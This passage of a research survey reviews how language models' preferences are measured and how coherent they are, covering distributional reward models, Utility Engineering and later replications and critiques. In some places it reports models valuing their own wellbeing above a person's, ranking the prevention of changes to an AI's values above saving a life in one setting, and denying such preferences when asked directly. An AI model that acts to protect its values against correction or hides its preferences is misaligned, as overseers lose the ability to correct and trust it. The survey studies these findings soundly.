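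Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a distribution of scores in place of a single score. Their Gaussian version is Case III of Thurstone's model with a neural network supplying each mean and variance, and another version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on prompts designed to get round safety training, and how often it agreed with annotators about helpfulness:

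| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
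| Fixed set of scores, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution reduced harmful choices only when each response was judged by its 1st percentile, which penalises responses that some annotators would rate very badly. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. The distributions also showed that the instructions were mixed. The text could explain a 0.53 share of the variation in scores for the Gaussian model trained on both kinds of data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone.

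A wide distribution is therefore a warning that judges may be applying different standards. It doesn't show which judges disagree or why, because the method uses only pooled choices. The method also draws the scores of two responses independently, so it cannot represent the fact that the people who love one response hate the other.

The most direct remedy is to estimate separate utilities for each judge. Few judges answer enough questions for this, so in practice the estimates also have to draw on answers from similar judges or on a network shared across judges. Once developers know who is in each group in the 90-10 example, they can give A to the people who want it and B to the rest without comparing utilities between people.

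When everyone must share one answer, as with a safety rule or a public leaderboard, personalisation is not possible and someone has to choose how to combine the groups' preferences. A wins under majority rule, but B wins if the aim is to maximise average utility or protect the worst-off group. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model makes this choice implicitly, by counting wins. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several training methods that make it explicit, including MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, but describes some of the work as still at the preprint stage.

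## Measuring the preferences of language models

In most of the methods described so far, people judge what a language model writes. Researchers can also make the language model the judge. They show it pairs of possible events, ask which it prefers, and fit utilities that describe its choices.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) learned utilities from the pairwise preferences of 23 language models. They concluded that large models have coherent value systems and that some of these values are disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

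### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and sent each prompt ten times, with the usual randomness in the model's answers. They averaged over the two orders to estimate the choice probability.

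To these probabilities they fitted Case III of the probit model, which gives each outcome its own mean and variance. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about cheaply, so an algorithm chose which pairs to compare:

1. Compare every outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others, and fit the model.
2. Among the pairs not yet compared, find those whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons.
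3. Ask about a random batch of these pairs, refit the model and return to step 2.

If too few pairs qualify, the algorithm relaxes both limits, then adds random pairs if it still needs more. With the same number of questions, the algorithm produced more accurate fits than choosing pairs at random. An optional last step adds the fit's own confident predictions to the data as if the language model had given those answers. These predictions make the data look more orderly, but they aren't evidence that the language model's choices are orderly.

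Larger models did better on almost every measure of coherence. Fitted utilities predicted more of the larger models' held-out choices, and these models' answers depended less on the order of the options. In the largest models, preferences formed cycles in less than 1% of sampled triples. When a question had no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

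Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple regressions on a model's internal activations as it processes a single outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities. So even before a model sees the alternative, its activations contain information about how it will choose. But the model may not use this information when it chooses, and a probe might pick up only how pleasant or terrible an outcome sounds.

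The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typos, relabelled the options or placed the questions after a long software task.

### How much order a high score requires

The argument from these results to coherent values starts with the claim that one utility function explains the choices. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by rounding both the predicted and the observed choice probabilities to a simple preference for one outcome, then counting how often the two matched. A prediction that a model will choose A 51% of the time therefore counts as correct even if the model chooses A 99% of the time. Because the rounded prediction depends only on which outcome has the higher mean utility, a high score is evidence for an ordering but little evidence of the distances between utilities.

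Even a crude ordering can score well. Imagine a judge that sorts the 500 outcomes into five equal grades, from terrible to excellent. It always picks the outcome with the better grade, and has an arbitrary preference, as if settled by a coin toss, between any two outcomes of the same grade. About a fifth of all pairs fall within a grade, and utilities predict half of those correctly by luck. A cycle requires three outcomes from the same grade, and even then only a quarter of triples form one. On randomly chosen pairs and triples, such judges would score as follows:

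| Judge | Held-out accuracy | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for every pair | 50% | 25% |
| Two grades | 75% | 6.2% |
| Five grades | 90% | 1.0% |
| Ten grades | 95% | 0.2% |

The largest models' cycle rates are too low for random choice, but a judge who sorted the outcomes into five equal grades and chose at random within each grade would also have a rate just below 1%. Because the outcomes are as different as a kayak and a global catastrophe, sorting them into a few grades may account for much of the models' apparent coherence.

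Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven newer models with four narrower sets of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from different countries. Average held-out accuracy was 94.4%, and the lowest of the 28 results was 88.9%. The method evidently replicates, but a judge that chose mostly by the number of lives would also score well on three of the four sets.

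Jee and Shaw (2026) used better baselines in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. They asked eight language models to choose between films, and compared the rate of cycles in the models' choices with the rates for two simulated judges. One judge chose by coin toss, and the other chose with the probabilities given by the fitted Bradley-Terry model. The second judge's rate shows how many cycles noise alone would produce if the Bradley-Terry model were correct. Scoring the predicted probabilities without rounding them would also test the distances between utilities.

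### Always choosing A

Forced choice is another difficulty, because a model with no preference still has to answer. If it always answers "A", averaging over both orders makes every pair a tie, so every outcome gets the same utility and the fit's accuracy depends on how the analyst rounds ties. The average strength of the model's preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues also report, would show the lack of preference, but accuracy alone might not.

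They reply that models express indifference by always choosing A. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when the options were \$3,000 and a car. It consistently took the money when they raised the sum to \$10,000, and the car when they lowered it to \$1,000. Across many models, averaging over the two orders also made the utilities predict held-out choices better.

This is good evidence that order effects can coexist with real preferences, but weaker evidence that the model uses "A" to signal indifference. If being listed first added a fixed bonus to an outcome's utility, GPT-4o would pick A whenever the two utilities differed by less than the bonus, and its preferred outcome otherwise. That would produce the same pattern and the same improvement in fit from averaging. Offering "no preference" as a third answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

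Some later models still have strong position effects. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two baby names 82% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash each did so 51% of the time. They also asked each question in 50 nearly identical wordings and found that the wording could change which features of a name or number the models favoured.

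### Does coherence grow with capability?

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models, the most capable being GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since appeared, so these results may not describe the current frontier. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, so each choice had a consequence. When choosing between two questions to answer, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate.

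Some of the trend came from position bias. Wang and colleagues showed the options in random order, so a model that always picks the first one produces cycles by chance. Without the most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions. For a second set of choices, between professional tasks, it was −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they count cycles as incoherence whether position bias or inconsistent values cause them. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict behaviour. But Mazeika and colleagues treat position bias as harmless indifference, so the two groups measure different things and call both coherence.

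Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made a more direct criticism. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should also predict choices about altered versions of the outcomes. They expanded outcomes from the original study into ladders of seven versions each, with the original in the middle and one desirable feature growing stronger at every step. People and another language model checked the ladders, and 100 remained. Each tested model compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair.

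A coherent judge should choose a higher (better) step of a ladder at least as often as a lower one when each is compared with the same statement. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladder-statement combinations passed this test at every step. Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on did best, at 80.1%. When the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time, but their choices didn't always follow that ordering when they compared the steps with something else.

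Bradley-Terry and the equal-variance probit model rule out such reversals. The Case III model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows some of them, since a better version with a larger variance can win less often against a weak opponent. The test is also very strict. GLM-4.5 Base passed only 10.1% of the time, but its results were as close to a curve without reversals as those of Opus 4.6, so many of its failures must have been small dips. A simple regression on a step's position in the ladder still predicted held-out choices well. These results suggest models have a broad ordering with many local inconsistencies.

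Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and the standard model passed 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% of the time with reasoning on, and 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% without it, so reasoning made more difference than size. The evidence for a capability trend is strongest when the comparison includes weak models, and the trend is much less certain among strong ones.

### Exchange rates between lives

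Claims about how much a model values different lives need more than an ordering. Mazeika and colleagues first asked the models about outcomes with different quantities, such as various numbers of lives in each country. They then fitted a curve to the utilities for each good $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, $a_X$ measures how strongly utility responds to $N$, and $b_X$ is the utility of one unit. The exchange rate is the number of units of $Y$ that has the same utility as a given number of units of $X$. If both curves have the same slope $a$, one unit of $X$ is worth $e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}$ units of $Y$. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with the quantity.

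Measured this way, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives, and one atheist's life roughly as much as ten Christian lives. The model also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

An exchange rate can be read directly from the choices if the data include an even split, such as between one Japanese life and ten American lives. Otherwise, the rate is calculated from the logarithmic curve, which requires an assumption that isn't part of the choice model. The curve often fitted very well, and Mazeika and colleagues left out goods for which it fitted badly. But we can't tell from a good fit whether a large exchange rate comes from a strong preference between countries or from a weak response to the number of lives.

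To see the difference, suppose that a judge picks one Japanese life over one American life 72% of the time. If the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the utility gap is 0.58. The exchange rate depends on how much the judge cares about the number of lives:

| Slope $a$ | Picks ten lives over one in the same country | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72% | 10 |
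| 0.5 | 88% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.8 |

The preference between the two countries is the same in every row. The rate is ten in the first row because the judge's choices depend only weakly on the number of lives, relative to its preference for Japan. This insensitivity would be a serious fault in a system making decisions about lives, but it is different from valuing one Japanese life as much as ten American ones.

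Order effects make exchange rates more uncertain. GPT-4o treated the car as equal to \$3,000, but its answers at \$1,000 and \$10,000 don't show where the even splits begin and end. If a model answers "A" in both orders over a wide range of quantities, many exchange rates fit its choices equally well, and the estimate depends on the curve.

Numerical answers may not fit on a single scale either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such amounts should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The answers violated this rule by so much that Ford and colleagues doubt any single utility function can summarise them. These judgements were about a person's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence of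 what a model itself prefers.

### The same question in a different setting

The original robustness checks changed the wording around a question but not the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. Each model could reason briefly before answering. The researchers tested all 1,225 pairs of 50 outcomes, ten times in each order in each setting, and fitted separate utilities for each setting.

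The broad ordering barely changed between settings (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. The utilities of animals, human lives and the model's own survival moved the most, while those of world events such as nuclear war moved the least. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other settings.

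This also shows why the earlier correlations were a fairly weak test. When outcomes range from nuclear war to a gift of \$1, two sets of utilities can correlate almost perfectly and still imply different choices in the comparisons that matter most. In a related test of preferences between countries, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choices significantly in 37% of comparisons between settings, but in only 10% of the tests that reworded the question.

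Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They gave "no change" a utility of zero, divided one outcome's utility by the other's in each of five settings, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. Picking the two extremes exaggerates the instability, since sampling error alone would make the ratios differ. A typical pair of settings differed by a factor of 1.55. The ratios also become erratic when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

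These are ratios of utilities, not exchange rates in Mazeika and colleagues' sense. If a life has twice the utility of \$1 million, its price could be far higher than \$2 million if utility grows logarithmically with money. The study is therefore better evidence that utilities depend on the setting than of how much any price would change.

The question with no stated task was one of the more unusual settings, so the results of earlier studies that used it may not represent an average of the other settings. Similarly, Jee and Shaw found that asking a model which film it would recommend to a general audience gave a different ranking from asking which film it preferred.

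### Do the utilities predict effort?

If utilities represent goals, a model might work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman told each model that its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation was an entry in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other language models then compared work written for a top-third outcome with work written for a bottom-third outcome, without being told which was which.

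Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The same test could detect other influences on quality:

| Difference between the two prompts | First version wins |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

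The models could do better work when asked, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the result for utilities. The last row shows that consequences can matter too, since the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. The gaps in utility may have been too small to have an effect, because in three of the four sets even the low-ranked outcomes saved lives. But the models also did no better work for high-ranked outcomes than when offered nothing.

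Other kinds of behaviour follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and co-authors, in which models' preferences predicted what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), however, models answering standard preference questions gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment than their choices in strategic games implied.

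Fitted utilities therefore seem to predict models' choices and advice better than they predict effort. Mazeika and colleagues are concerned that models will act on their utilities, so this leaves a gap in the argument for coherent values. Their test of free-form answers fills only part of that gap, because naming the painting to save is still a stated choice.

### Education and trained variants

Other researchers already use the method to measure preferences. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, applied it to GPT-5.1. A panel of experts agreed on 48 teaching principles, and Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each: one that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that went against it. GPT-5.1 compared each of the 10,296 pairs of scenarios ten times. The utilities predicted 92.79% of its preferences, and 99.78% of sampled triples contained no cycles.

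A judge that could only tell good, neutral and bad scenarios apart would reach about 84% and 97.3%, so GPT-5.1's ordering is finer than that. Its choices mostly agreed with the experts where the experts agreed with one another, but the experts were divided about emotional support. In the final round, only 5.9% wanted an AI to provide it directly, while the rest were split between referring the student to a person and doing either, depending on the situation. GPT-5.1 favoured emotional responsiveness, but its choices don't establish whether it also tutors this way.

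In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) used fitted utilities to check whether further training damages a model. They trained models on invented documents to instill new beliefs or habits, then measured the models' preferences over 500 unrelated items. Their measure, decisiveness, is the average of $|2p - 1|$ over all pairs, scaled to run from 0 to 100, where $p$ is the fitted choice probability. A model that splits evenly on every pair scores 0, and one that splits 80 to 20 on every pair scores 60.

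| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Ordinary training trains the finished chatbot on the documents. Grafting instead trains an earlier version of the model on them, then adds the resulting changes to the finished chatbot. Grafting preserved more decisiveness than ordinary training in all three models, although the DeepSeek result comes from a single training run.

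Measuring decisiveness requires less of the utilities than computing an exchange rate does. Utilities are expressed in units of noise, so they are a natural measure of how consistently a model chooses but a poor measure of how strong its preferences are. A fall in decisiveness could still mean that the model answers more randomly, sees less difference between the items, or picks "A" more often regardless of the options.
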